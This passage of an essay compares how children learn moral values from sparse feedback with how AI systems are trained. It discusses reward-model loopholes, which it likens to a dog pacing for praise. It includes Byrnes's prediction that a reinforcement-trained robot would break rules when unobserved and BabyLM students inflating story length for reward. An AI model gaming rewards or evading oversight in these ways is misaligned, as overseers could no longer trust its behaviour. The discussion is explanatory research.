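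A list of 2^1000 candidates can include every rule that can be written in 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of ordinary text. "Don't hurt people unless it prevents something worse" is short enough, but only a learner that already knows what counts as hurting could use it. A learner without that concept would need a far longer rule that listed harms such as bites, burns and insults, and so a far longer list of candidates. A learner that already has the concept, whether from biology, experience or pretraining, therefore needs fewer corrections.

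The guarantee holds only if the true rule is on the list and the answers are correct. Human judgements are often incorrect, as annotators show when they reverse their own choices. If the answers contain mistakes or no candidate rule is perfect, the learner has to estimate each rule's error rate instead of discarding a rule the first time it fails. Estimating these rates to within five percentage points takes about 3,500 examples for a million candidate rules and 140,000 for 2^1000.

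New cases must also resemble the old ones. A girl who has only seen towers that she herself might knock over could meet the 5 per cent standard on familiar cases and still be wrong every time a dog is about to knock one over. Developers have the same problem when a model that learned from short conversations starts doing long tasks on its own.

### Why behaviour can't settle what people value

Even unlimited examples of what people do would leave it unclear what they value. The youngest children in the sticker study kept most of their stickers. They may have cared about having stickers and got what they wanted, or they may have cared about fairness and fallen short of it, and the number of stickers they gave fits both explanations.

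Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is general. They describe a person as a pair: a reward function R, which represents what the person values, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π:

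p(R) = π

For any behaviour and any values, there is a planner that would turn those values into that behaviour. The person might value nothing and act from fixed habit, want to do exactly what they do at every moment and do it perfectly, or want the opposite and fail every time. More observation can't help, because the proof assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

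Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't help either. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the values and planner together. Each of those absurd explanations needs little more than a description of the behaviour. Reversing both the values and the planner also adds almost nothing to the length, so a sensible account of someone's values is about as simple as its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that a realistic account would be longer than the absurd ones, because it has to include details such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate.

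The reward models that developers use and the model by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues both assume that people choose what they value, apart from random slips. More data averages out random slips but doesn't correct systematic mistakes. If annotators tend to prefer confident answers because they can't check the facts, another million comparisons will only strengthen the reward model's inference that people value confidence.

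Armstrong and Mindermann reply to the pessimistic reading of their own result by noting that people constantly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and often agree. People must therefore share some assumptions about what humans are likely to value and what counts as a mistake. A machine with the same "normative assumptions" could learn the rest from data. Armstrong and Mindermann call one early attempt promising. That system starts by assuming people are rational apart from random slips, then adjusts its model of how they plan to fit their systematic errors.

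Another option is to look at how someone reaches a decision. In an example from the paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may want his money and think she has the better cards, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think from his confident manner that he will win. She calls either way, but if she were a program, we could check whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. We would still need to know what the program's variables stood for, which is much harder to establish for a brain.

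We could also ask people what they value, much as the sticker study asked children how much they ought to give. But talking is also behaviour, and we can use it as evidence of their values only if we assume that people mostly mean what they say. That assumption is reasonable, but it has to come from somewhere other than the behaviour it helps to explain.

The result also matters less for some kinds of learning. A girl who only wants to know which acts her parents will forbid can predict their reactions without working out what they ultimately care about. She needs to know what they care about when she wants to improve on their example, or when they make a mistake. An AI system meant to help people do better than they would by themselves needs this knowledge all the time. It might pick up the usual human assumptions in pretraining, since novels and advice columns are full of people explaining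 what others really wanted and why they failed to get it. Its developers would still be assuming that those explanations are broadly right.

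## Are children's biases about right and wrong inborn?

A child who learns a rule from a few corrections must already expect certain kinds of rules. Some philosophers and psychologists, known as moral nativists, think evolution gave children these expectations. Their critics think children work them out with the same abilities they use to learn about everything else. If the critics are right, children must get the information from their surroundings, and a language model might find much of it in text. But a model would start without something that almost every child has if the nativists are right.

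### The poverty of the moral stimulus

The philosophers Gilbert Harman, Susan Dwyer and John Mikhail have each applied the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument to morality. Harman and Mikhail begin with judgements that people make easily but struggle to explain. In an online study published in 2007, Marc Hauser and colleagues asked people about a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. 85 per cent said it was permissible to divert the trolley onto a side track, where it would kill one person. Only 12 per cent said it was permissible to push a man in front of the trolley to stop it, although that would also kill one and save five. The difference would be explained by the doctrine of double effect, which holds that causing harm as a side effect of doing good can be acceptable even when causing the same harm as a means to that good is not.

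The nativist argument then goes like this:

1. Ordinary people, including young children, make judgements that fit a subtle principle.
2. They make them about cases they have never met, so they must be applying the principle, even if they can't state it.
3. Nobody teaches them the principle, and the examples they meet fit other principles just as well.
4. General-purpose learning could not pick out the right principle from those examples.
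5. So something inborn and specific to morality must favour it.

Harman thought it unclear how people could have learned the principle of double effect from everyday examples, which suggested to him that it might be built in. Mikhail adds that three- and four-year-olds already use a person's intention to distinguish two acts with the same result. Dwyer relies instead on children's early ability to distinguish moral rules from conventions.

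Critics have attacked almost every step. People's judgements may not fit double effect. Joshua Greene and colleagues found in 2009 that about twice as many people approved of killing the man on the footbridge when a switch dropped him through a trapdoor as when someone pushed him. His death is the means of saving the others in both cases, so people seem to be reacting partly to the pushing. The results of *No Fair!* also make it unclear whether young children draw Dwyer's distinction.

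The philosopher Kim Sterelny doubts that people need a hidden principle to judge a new case. They may compare it with cases they remember and react the same way, much as a doctor can recognise a disease without consulting a definition. Sterelny also thinks the analogy between morality and grammar is poor. Adults hardly ever explain syntax to toddlers, but they state moral rules, argue about them and tell stories that illustrate them. Each generation also shapes the environment its children learn in, through games, chores and supervised play. Sterelny compares these children to apprentices in a workshop, who learn a great deal that nobody deliberately teaches them.

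Nichols uses the size principle to answer the claim about general-purpose learning. A learner that applies it still needs concepts such as intention and cause. Some of these may be inborn, but they are just as useful outside morality, for example in predicting what a dog will do next. Prinz similarly argues that morality is a by-product of capacities that did not evolve for learning moral rules, such as feeling bad when punished and understanding other minds.

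Everyone in this dispute agrees that children are born with some mental equipment, but they disagree about whether any of it is specifically moral. The trolley cases can't settle that, because the adults who judge them have had decades to learn, much longer than babies have.

### Do babies prefer helpers?

In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom reported an experiment with 12 six-month-olds and 16 ten-month-olds. Each infant watched a wooden shape with eyes try and fail to climb a hill. Then either a second shape, the helper, pushed the climber up from below, or a third, the hinderer, pushed it back down. The researchers alternated these scenes until the infant lost interest, then offered the helper and the hinderer side by side and noted which the infant reached for. All 12 younger infants and 14 of the older ones chose the helper. If six-month-olds chose at random, all 12 would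 pick the helper about once in 4,000 experiments.

The researchers also tested whether infants simply liked things that push upwards. When the object on the hill had no eyes and never moved by itself, infants showed no preference. In another experiment, most infants chose a helper over a neutral bystander, and a bystander over a hinderer.

Other psychologists suggested a simpler explanation. The climber bounced when it reached the top, so infants might have liked the helper only because they associated it with bouncing. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, tested the two explanations against each other. Infants favoured the helper when the climber kept its eyes on the top of the hill, which suggests that they were responding to what the climber was trying to do.

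Later studies had trouble repeating the results. In the original version of a related puppet show, one puppet helped another to open a box and a third slammed the lid, and 75 per cent of nine-month-olds chose the helper. *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers* (Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues, 2015) reports two repeats of this experiment, in which 62.5 and 50 per cent chose the helper, neither reliably different from chance. *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone, 2020) reports a repeat of the hill experiment, using animated videos and detailed advice from Hamlin, in which 16 of 32 infants reached for the helper.

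These studies were all small, so the ManyBabies project, in which laboratories around the world run the same infant experiment, organised a much larger one. *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025) reports that 37 laboratories tested 1,018 infants aged five and a half to ten and a half months, of whom 567 provided usable data. Of those who saw the climber, 49.3 per cent chose the helper. Of those who saw an object without eyes, 55.9 per cent chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from 50 per cent. The original figure was 93 per cent, and with this many infants even a true preference of 60 per cent would very probably have shown up.

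Hamlin took part in the replication and accepts that it failed, but still thinks infants prefer helpers. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026) argue that the preference has appeared with many kinds of characters and actions, and that it holds up when researchers pool successful and failed studies. But one of the pooled analyses they cite is from 2018, so it can't include the ManyBabies result. Pooling also overstates an effect if researchers tend not to publish their failures.

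Woo and Hamlin's team also ran new experiments over Zoom, with 141 infants aged 11 months in all. They used a scene in which one puppet drops its ball and another either returns it or takes it away, because earlier studies found a larger effect with this scene than with the box. When the puppets behaved consistently, infants looked longer at the helper. In the next experiment, a puppet acted one way four times and then did the opposite once, and infants preferred the more helpful puppet in only one of the planned analyses. When the exception came first, they showed no preference.

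Real people are much less consistent than puppets. A mother who returns her daughter's ball also takes away the scissors, and the mothers Dahl observed intervened about ten times an hour. If one exception in five confuses an 11-month-old, a preference for helpers would be of limited use for learning right from wrong at home. Infants seem to get better at handling inconsistency as they grow, since Woo and colleagues mention an earlier study in which 15- to 18-month-olds coped with inconsistent characters.

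Even a perfect replication would not have shown that the preference is inborn, because by six months an infant has been fed well over a thousand times and could have learned to like those who help. A failed replication doesn't refute nativism either, because inborn traits can appear late, as puberty does. But the hill experiment was the best-known evidence that moral evaluation begins before children have had much chance to learn it, and the largest test of that experiment found no preference for the helper.

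### Twins and adopted children

Genetic studies approach the problem from the other end and ask why some children are kinder than others. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Suppose a trait depends on genes (h²), on surroundings that make siblings alike (c²) and on everything else. The correlation between identical twins should then be h² + c², and between fraternal twins ½h² + c². Subtracting one from the other gives:

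h² = 2 × (identical correlation − fraternal correlation)

In 2006, Ariel Knafo and Robert Plomin reported on a study that asked the parents of 9,319 pairs of British twins how helpful and considerate their children were. At age two, kindness scores correlated at 0.79 for identical twins and 0.63 for fraternal twins, which puts the genetic share of the variation (h²) at 0.32 and the share from a common home (c²) at 0.47. By age seven, the genetic share had risen to 0.61 and the share from a common home had fallen to 0.03.

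The calculation assumes that people don't treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect their kindness. The result also depends on how researchers measure kindness. When Marinus van IJzendoorn and colleagues watched seven-year-old twins decide how much money to give to charity, they found no genetic influence on the amount. Their sample was far smaller, and one donation is a poor guide to a child's character. But parents' ratings may partly reflect a child's general temperament.

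Researchers have found particularly strong genetic influence on callous-unemotional traits, which include a lack of guilt, little concern for others' feelings and shallow emotions. In 2005, Essi Viding and colleagues analysed teachers' ratings of 3,687 pairs of seven-year-old twins and attributed about two-thirds of the difference between very callous children and the rest to genes, and almost none to growing up in the same home. Among badly behaved children, antisocial behaviour was much more heritable in those who were callous (81 per cent) than in those who were not (30 per cent).

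Ordinary discipline seems to affect callous children less. In 1997, Paul Frick's group studied 166 children aged six to 13, most of whom had come to a clinic with behavioural problems. Ineffective parenting was associated with worse behaviour in most children, but callous children behaved badly regardless of how they were parented. David Hawes and Mark Dadds later trained the parents of boys with serious behavioural problems. Time-outs worked less well on callous boys and upset them less, though these boys responded to rewards about as well as the others did.

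An adoption study separates genes from upbringing more cleanly, because one mother provides the genes and another raises the child. Luke Hyde and colleagues followed 561 adoptive families and reported in 2016 that toddlers were more callous if their biological mothers had a history of severe antisocial behaviour, even though most of the toddlers had little or no contact with those mothers. But toddlers whose adoptive mothers often praised and encouraged them were less callous, and with enough encouragement the inherited risk largely disappeared. So genes can change how a child responds to guidance, but guidance can still help.

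### What heritability does and doesn't show

Heritability measures how much of the difference between people in a particular population is associated with genetic differences. It can't measure what people have in common. Genes give almost everyone ten fingers, and most people with fewer lost them in accidents, so the number of fingers has a low heritability. Likewise, if every child had the same inborn aversion to hurting people, that aversion would have a heritability of zero.

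A heritable trait also needn't have its own inborn mechanism. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller co-wrote a study showing that how much people talk and text on their phones is heritable, yet people can't have evolved a mechanism specifically for texting. Genes presumably affect phone use through something more general, such as sociability. Genes can also act through the body. One reader of *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, an essay by the AI alignment researcher Steven Byrnes, suggested that genes for being small and weak could make people more anxious because aggressive people are more dangerous to them.

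Gamma and Liebrenz, in *Rethinking heritability*, distinguish this statistic from the everyday biological idea that parents pass on traits through their genes, and they consider the statistic of little use. That goes too far here, since the twin studies show that children who get similar guidance can differ for genetic reasons. But nativists are making a claim about what all children inherit, which the statistic doesn't measure.

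The tiny figure for a shared home is just as easy to misread. It shows only that the usual differences between homes did little to make seven-year-old siblings alike in kindness. These twin studies can't show what would happen to children without basic care and guidance, because nearly every family in them fed its children, talked to them and told them not to hit.

Callous-unemotional traits are more informative, because they suggest which inborn biases matter. Rachael Bedford and colleagues showed 213 five-week-old babies a human face and a red ball. Babies who followed the face more closely had fewer callous-unemotional traits at two and a half. A child who rarely looks at her brother's face will miss much of how he reacts when she hits him. An inborn bias, such as attending to faces, could therefore make moral learning much easier without containing any rule about right and wrong.

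### Simple rewards or social drives?

AI alignment researchers, who study how to give AI systems the goals people intend, have had a similar argument. In 2022 Alex Turner and Quintin Pope proposed shard theory, an account of how people come to value things. In this theory, the genome provides fairly crude reward circuits, which make sugar pleasant and pain unpleasant, and most of the rest of the brain learns from scratch. Each reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it. If a girl shares a biscuit with her brother and enjoys the laughter that follows, thoughts about cheering him up become a little more likely to guide her next time. Over the years, such thoughts grow into "shards", which are learned influences that affect decisions in particular situations.

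Turner and Pope argue that the genome couldn't hardwire most values. A child learns the concept of fairness, and the brain cells that come to represent it presumably differ from one child to another, so genes can't target those cells to make a child like fairness. Genes can only make certain experiences rewarding, and the rest has to be learned.

Miller objects that shard theory is a blank-slate theory with a few instincts added. Genes build hearts and retinas without access to finished ones, so he sees no reason they couldn't build complex values too. He cites a 2015 meta-analysis of 17,804 traits in twins, which put average heritability at 0.49, and other studies finding that political values are about 40 per cent heritable. Many traits also become more heritable with age, as kindness did among the British twins. Miller thinks shard theory implies the opposite, because experience should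 gradually outweigh whatever genes set up before birth.

The heritability figures don't settle whether these biases are inborn. Turner replied that mathematical skill is probably heritable too, though evolution is unlikely to have hard-coded it. Genes could affect the initial wiring or learning speed of certain brain regions, which might later do mathematics. Miller's comparison with the heart also leaves out part of the argument. A heart grows in the same place in everyone, but a child has to learn the concept of fairness before a bias can attach to it.

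Byrnes thinks we should expect personality to be heritable if people learn from inborn rewards. People differ genetically in what they find rewarding, and throughout their lives they move towards what suits them. A child who would enjoy authoritarian politics may never hear of it at home, but will probably come across it as an adult. This would explain why heritability rises with age and parents' influence fades, though Byrnes stresses in *Heritability* that the rule that parenting hardly matters has many important exceptions.

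However, Byrnes thinks the inborn rewards are much more specific than sugar and pain. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he divides the brain into a part that learns from scratch and a part, including the hypothalamus and brainstem, that contains inborn drives. Some of these drives are social and produce compassion, spite and a sense of fairness. He proposes a "sympathy reward", which makes us feel good when a friend is happy, and an "approval reward", which makes us feel good when people we admire think well of us. The approval reward also works when we only imagine their opinion, which could explain why people take pride in following a rule when nobody is watching. Byrnes estimates that describing all the inborn rewards would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult likes would take millions or billions.

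This would neatly explain internalisation, but it is speculative. Byrnes traces the social rewards to small groups of cells in the hypothalamus that nobody has yet identified. A critic also pointed out that wanting approval is a better explanation for following norms than for punishing others who break them. Byrnes answered that people get angry at those who spoil things for them, and that others learn to read anger at a rule-breaker as a sign of commitment to the rule.

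Byrnes uses the same theory to argue that parents have far less control over a child's rewards than it seems. A child who enjoys defiance might get that inner reward 3,000 times a day, always at exactly the right moment, while praise comes a few times a day and may not be welcome. The 3,000 figure is only illustrative, and "a few times" is too low for the Kansas families, where children heard roughly 70 to 460 encouraging words a day. But even frequent praise can be mistimed, because parents can't see what a child is thinking and sometimes praise one who has just got away with something. The number of feedback events therefore doesn't measure their effect, which depends on what the child finds rewarding.

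### A learner without the rewards

On Turner and Pope's account, a learner with different rewards would develop different values, even if it grew up in an ordinary family. They still think a machine might learn human values, because rewards don't need to spell out the values they produce. Someone who understood how human rewards and experiences lead to kindness might be able to reproduce the process in a machine, just as engineers built aeroplanes without repeating the evolution of birds.

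Miller's view suggests that copying a few simple rewards would not be enough. He doesn't describe a learner that lacks what evolution built into humans, but it would presumably be missing many human values, including those that normally emerge only at puberty or parenthood, and more upbringing would not make up for them.

Byrnes makes the most specific prediction. Suppose an engineer secretly presses a reward button whenever a robot follows a rule. Byrnes expects the robot to learn to want people to notice it following rules, and to break them when it can avoid being caught. A person with an approval reward would instead come to care about being the sort of person who follows rules. He thinks AI systems built mainly on reinforcement learning will have nothing like this reward unless programmers deliberately add it, and nobody yet knows how. Language models are different because they learn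 by imitating people who have this reward. They behave to some extent as if they wanted approval, but Byrnes doesn't know whether that will last as they become more capable.

In *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, Scott Viteri is more optimistic about learners that start out very unlike people. He argues that training matters more than the hardware or the learning algorithm, and that any minds capable of cooperating on a large scale will tend towards similar values. He thinks even octopuses would have reasonably human values if they had built a global economy and invented language models. But he admits he hasn't shown that large-scale cooperation requires human values, and he expects AI to become powerful enough to destroy people before the pressure to cooperate makes it wise.

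The closest human evidence comes from people with unusually weak concern for others. Byrnes attributes sociopathy mainly to weak approval and sympathy rewards. In 2012 Eyal Aharoni and colleagues asked 109 prison inmates which of a set of acts would be wrong even if no rule forbade them. Inmates with higher overall psychopathy scores did about as well as the others. Together with the studies of callous children, this suggests that people can learn what others condemn without caring much about it, and that ordinary discipline is a poor way to make such people care. But these people still had human bodies, human fears and at least some social feelings, so a machine with none of these could turn out very differently.

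## What does interaction with caregivers add?

The other main explanation of how children learn values from so little guidance is that caregivers deliver it well. They react to what the child has just done, answer questions and give reasons, and the child usually loves them. Some of this helps the child work out the rule, and some makes the child care about following it.

### Corrections and questions where the child is unsure

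Suppose the girl is learning how hard she may pat the cat. The limit lies somewhere on a scale from 0 to 100, and at first she has no idea where. If she watches other people pat the cat at random strengths and hears which pats were too hard, she learns something only when a pat falls in the range she is still unsure about. After m random pats, that range is on average about 200 / (m + 1) wide, so she needs roughly 200 examples to narrow it to one unit. If she tries a pat in the middle of the range each time, every verdict halves it:

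width after k verdicts = 100 / 2^k

If a learner can choose which cases to test, seven yes-or-no verdicts are enough to find the limit among a hundred levels of force, because each verdict can halve the remaining range. A toddler who pats a little harder each time until somebody says "gentle" is also testing cases near the limit, though less efficiently. Corrections of a child's own behaviour tend to be informative because they come where her current rule is wrong. Similarly, Christiano and colleagues found that their simulated robot learned poorly when they collected all the human judgements before training began. However, caregivers can't correct mistakes that a child has had no chance to make.

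A child can learn about a rule by asking, without breaking it first. Michelle Chouinard analysed recordings of four young children in 2007 and found that they asked adults about 76 information-seeking questions an hour, on all kinds of subjects. In 2009 Brandy Frazier, Susan Gelman and Henry Wellman reported that preschoolers tended to repeat a "why" question if the adult's reply didn't explain anything. A child who keeps asking "why not?" can therefore get the reason that a plain "no" left out. Asking this often can't be essential, though, because Tsimane' children have very little one-to-one conversation with adults and still learn their community's customs.

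### Praise and blame as messages

A father says "well done" whenever his daughter puts a toy in the box. If she treats praise as something to collect, she should take the toy out and put it back in to earn another "well done", but if she treats it as a sign of what her father wants, she will put away the remaining toys and stop.

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, describe both kinds of learner mathematically. The collector chooses whatever action has the highest value:

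value = f₀ + γf₁ + γ²f₂ + …

Here f₀ is the feedback on the action itself, f₁ is the feedback on the next one, and so on. The number γ is between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The other learner asks which behaviour the teacher probably has in mind, and updates its answer by Bayes' rule:

P(target | feedback) ∝ P(target) × P(feedback | target)

Ho and colleagues studied which kind of learner people have in mind when they teach. They asked 39 adults to help train dogs to follow a path to a house without stepping on the garden. Each participant saw 24 separate moves on a three-by-three grid and responded to each on a scale from a mild electric shock to "a few delicious treats". Thirty-six participants gave feedback that contained at least one loop of moves with a net reward, so a dog that wanted only rewards could walk round the loop for ever and never enter the house.

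In a later experiment, 180 people each trained a simulated dog over ten game days. The dogs learned to keep to the path whichever algorithm controlled them, but only those that read feedback as messages reliably learned to go into the house. The others tended to pace up and down the path collecting praise, and their trainers didn't reduce the praise to stop them. The results were similar when another 180 people trained a simulated four-year-old to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet.

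One version of the message-reading algorithm started by treating all 2,592 possible ways of behaving on the grid as equally likely. Identifying the right one takes just over 11 bits, so a dozen well-placed verdicts could be enough. A learner that collects rewards can do worse with extra praise on the path, because the praise makes the loop more attractive. The amount of feedback a learner needs therefore depends on whether it treats feedback as a message or as a reward.

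These experiments show how adults teach simulated pupils. Evidence about how people receive feedback supports the same conclusion. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expect a harmless punishment that sends a clear message to work as well as a harmful one. Asaba, Hembacher and colleagues (2018) studied whether children notice that praise from someone who praises everything means less than praise from someone selective. They do, as the title indicates: *Young children use statistical evidence to infer the informativeness of praise*. A child who can do this won't learn much from a grandmother who calls every drawing wonderful, but won't be misled by the praise.

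Language model training usually combines the two readings. A reward model treats human judgements as evidence, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to maximise the reward model's scores. If the scores have a loophole, the language model can learn to exploit it, as the dog learned to pace the path.

### Reasons that point to the victim

Psychologists use the term induction for explaining to a child how her behaviour affected someone else, as in "Look, your brother's crying because you pushed him." Hoffman, who argued that guilt about harming others originates in discipline encounters, thinks induction contributes more to it than any other part of those encounters. The parent has to apply enough pressure to make the child listen. The explanation then directs her attention to her brother's distress, which she begins to share, and to the fact that she caused it. After many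 such episodes, the thought of pushing him makes her feel guilty without her having to remember who taught her. If her father only shouts, she attends to his anger and what he might do next, which matter much less to her when he is out of the room.

Krevans and Gibbs (1996) tested part of this theory on 78 children aged about 11 to 14, using questionnaires and other measures from the children, their mothers and their teachers. Children whose parents relied on induction more than on force were more helpful and considerate. They were also more empathic, and their empathy statistically accounted for the link between discipline and helpfulness. Measures of guilt, which is central to Hoffman's theory, showed few such links. Contrary to expectations, the part of induction most strongly related to children's behaviour was parents saying they were disappointed, which is more about the parent's feelings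 and the standard the child fell short of than about the victim. The effect of expressing disappointment may also change as children grow up. *Parental discipline, child inhibitory control and prosocial behaviors* (Yavuz, Dys and Malti, 2022) found that the link between parents' disappointment and children's sympathy depended on age.

Krevans and Gibbs measured everything at about the same time, so parents may have found it easier to reason with children who were already considerate. In *Caregivers' Everyday Moral Reasoning Predicts Young Children's Aggressive, Prosocial, and Moral Development*, Essler and Paulus followed much younger children for five months. On nine evenings, 220 mothers of children aged 5 to 46 months answered questions on their phones about the worst thing their child had done to anyone that day, how they had reacted, and what the child did next. They described 884 incidents,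 69 per cent of them physical, such as hitting or biting.

After a mother reasoned with her child, the odds that the child made amends, offered an excuse or otherwise showed that they thought they had behaved badly were about 2.7 times as high. After a reprimand, the odds of crying were about 3.6 times as high. Five months later, mothers who had reasoned more reported that their children were less aggressive and shared and comforted others more, but not that they helped more or were less defiant. Mothers who gave more direct instructions also reported more sharing, so the results don't show an advantage for reasoning over instructions in every respect.

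This is weaker support for induction than it first appears. Only 72 mothers took part in the follow-up, and each long-term result comes from about 60 of them, although the researchers had calculated that they needed at least 103. The mothers reported both their own behaviour and their children's. The long-term analysis included three kinds of reaction by the mother, but not the child's age or initial behaviour. Mothers reasoned more with older children, and older children may comfort people more whatever their mothers say.

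The study's categories also don't match Hoffman's theory well. "That hurts!" counted towards the scale for direct instructions, along with "No!", while "You are not allowed to do that!" counted as reasoning. So we can learn something from the study about mothers who talk more about misbehaviour, but little about whether pointing to the victim is what helps.

Even if Hoffman is wrong about guilt, giving a child a reason can still reduce the number of corrections needed, because "it hurts him" applies to pinching and biting as well as pushing.

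### Knowing a rule before caring about it

In 1988 Gertrud Nunner-Winkler and Beate Sodian told children a story in which one child secretly takes another's sweets, and asked how the thief would feel. Four-year-olds generally know that stealing is wrong, but about three-quarters of them expected the thief to feel good, mostly because the theft had succeeded. Only about one in ten eight-year-olds expected this. Psychologists call this character the happy victimiser.

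As in the sticker study, children can state the rule some years before they weigh it against what they want. A test that only asked them whether stealing is wrong would not detect this delay.

But children's predictions about a thief are an imperfect guide to their own feelings. In 2003 Monika Keller and colleagues reported that children were more likely to expect bad feelings when they imagined themselves as the wrongdoer. Much younger children can also be upset by something they have done. Kochanska and Aksan (2006), in *Children's Conscience and Self-Regulation*, describe an experiment in which a woman shows a child something she treasures and asks the child to be careful with it. The researchers have rigged the object to fall apart in the child's hands. They then record whether the child looks away, tenses up, confesses or apologises. Some children show reliably more distress than others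 before their second birthday. (The woman soon returns with an identical object and says that it is mended.)

The two findings may be compatible. The toddler with the broken object has gained nothing and is facing the person she has let down, whereas the thief in the story has the sweets and the victim is somewhere else. If young children feel bad mainly when they can see that someone is upset, they still have to learn to feel bad when they have got what they wanted and nobody has noticed. Induction could help them learn this because it links the child's success to the victim's loss, but none of these studies tested whether it does.

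### A relationship that makes children willing

Grazyna Kochanska's research group has directly measured how children behave when no adult is present. It ran three long-term studies of about 100 families each, together covering the first six years of life. In one test, a parent forbids a child to touch some very attractive toys and then leaves the room. In another, the child has to carry on alone with a dull job such as tidying up. In a third, the child plays a game for prizes that is impossible to win without cheating. The group secretly observes how long each child holds out and how seriously the child breaks the rules.

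Children who had eagerly followed their parents' requests behaved better in these tests than those who had complied only under pressure. The eager children also imitated their parents more readily, which suggests a general willingness to be guided. Kochanska and Aksan regard this willingness as the earliest form of conscience.

They found that the relationship between parent and child matters. They call a good one a mutually responsive orientation, in which the two cooperate, respond to each other's signals and enjoy being together. Children who had such a relationship with their mothers in the first two years tended to enjoy their mothers' company more in the third year, and children who enjoyed it more behaved better when tested at about five. This held even after the researchers allowed for the children's earlier enjoyment and earlier behaviour. Children whose mothers relied on force showed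 less guilt and kept fewer rules when alone.

The effect of discipline also depended on the child's temperament. Gentle discipline predicted good behaviour mainly in fearful children, whom a mild rebuke makes uneasy enough to pay attention to it. Fearless children hardly react to a mild rebuke, and a harsher one may only make them resentful. For them, a secure and responsive relationship predicted good behaviour better than gentle discipline did. Kochanska's group found the same pattern when it measured fearfulness by how strongly children's skin responded to emotional stimuli.

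Interaction therefore relies on inborn biases and does not replace them. For it to work, the child must already be inclined to worry about a rebuke or to enjoy being with someone.

### Do parents cause the difference?

A calm mother who reasons with her son may find him well behaved because the reasoning works, because he inherited her calmness, or because he is easy to reason with. Kathleen Anderson, Hugh Lytton and David Romney tested the last possibility in 1986 by having mothers of boys with serious behaviour problems and mothers of other boys spend time with each other's sons. Both groups of mothers were more negative and demanding with the boys who had behaviour problems, which suggests that difficult children bring out harsher treatment.

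Kochanska's group allowed for this by measuring how defiant the children were, and the link between force and worse behaviour remained. But that doesn't remove the effect of shared genes that make a parent short-tempered and a child impulsive. The adoption study of callous toddlers avoided this genetic problem, but adoptive mothers also react to how their child behaves. Only random assignment deals with both problems, and researchers can't randomly assign children to harsh parents.

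Charles Nelson, Nathan Fox and Charles Zeanah began the Bucharest Early Intervention Project in 2000, when large numbers of Romanian children lived in institutions where a few staff on rotating shifts looked after many of them. The project randomly assigned half of 136 children, aged from about six months to two and a half years, to better care with foster families it recruited and supported. The rest stayed in the usual care. At three and a half, about half of the fostered children were securely attached to a caregiver, compared with fewer than a fifth of the others.

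Kathryn Humphreys and colleagues (2015) measured callous-unemotional traits when the children were about 12. Boys assigned to foster care were less callous than boys in the other group. The benefit seemed to come through caregivers who responded when a boy was upset, rather than through warmth in general. Girls in the two groups did not differ. Many children in the comparison group had left the institutions by then, which probably made the difference between the groups smaller.

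The trial is the best evidence here that caregiving itself affects how much children come to care about others, because children were assigned to foster families at random. But the effect appeared only in boys, so it needs to be replicated. Foster care also changed nearly everything at once, from toys and conversation to having one person to rely on, so the trial can't separate the effects of reasons, corrections and affection. And because it compares ordinary family life with severe deprivation, it provides little evidence about whether a reasonably kind parent who explains a lot raises a more considerate child than one who explains less.

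### Training small language models by interaction

Researchers can't give one child praise without reasons and another reasons without praise, but they can run this kind of experiment on language models. So far they have done so to study how models learn language.

Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Once Upon a Time*, trained a small GPT-2 model on the BabyLM text and then had it tell stories. Every story began with the same opening, about a faraway land. A larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, acted as teacher and gave each story up to three points each for readability, coherence and creativity. The student learned by reinforcement from this reward:

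reward = [(total points) / 9 + 0.4 × (length / 100)] / 1.4

A further term kept the student from drifting too far from what it had learned in pretraining. Story length was measured in tokens, up to a maximum of 100. Adding 30 tokens to a story raised the reward by 0.086, slightly more than the 0.079 gained from one more point from the teacher. Weaker students learned to write longer stories that weren't much better.

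A student that had processed 90 million words before the storytelling began ended up scoring better than one that had processed 500 million words and told no stories for feedback. Mayer Martins and colleagues count the storytelling as less than one million words of input, so it improved scores more than a further 410 million words of pretraining did. However, the pretraining text was only about 90 million words long, so the extra 410 million were repeats, which probably taught the student less than new text would have.

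The improvement was also modest in absolute terms, with the successful student averaging 2.3 points out of nine. Its teacher also graded it, and no panel of human readers checked whether the stories had improved. On the standard language tests, a student with more pretraining hardly changed after the storytelling, except that its score for keeping track of objects rose from 30.3 to 33.1 per cent.

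Measured in feedback events, this training wasn't small. Each student told 331,200 stories and received three scores for each one. That amount of feedback is within the range estimated for an American four-year-old. Three scores from 0 to 3 can convey at most six bits, so the teacher gave each student at most about two million bits.

Students also had to process enough text before feedback could help them. One that had processed only 20 million words learned to tell longer stories, but they were still very bad. Mayer Martins and colleagues put the threshold between 20 and 50 million words. Salhan, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development*, found a similar limit with a more conversational method. Their teacher rewrote the student's replies, and the student learned to prefer the rewritten versions. This made the replies of a student trained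 on 100 million words more grammatical and better connected. Students trained on less text benefited inconsistently, and tended to repeat themselves or become incoherent. Adjusting the teacher's vocabulary to the student's level, as parents do, added little.

### What real parents' replies can teach

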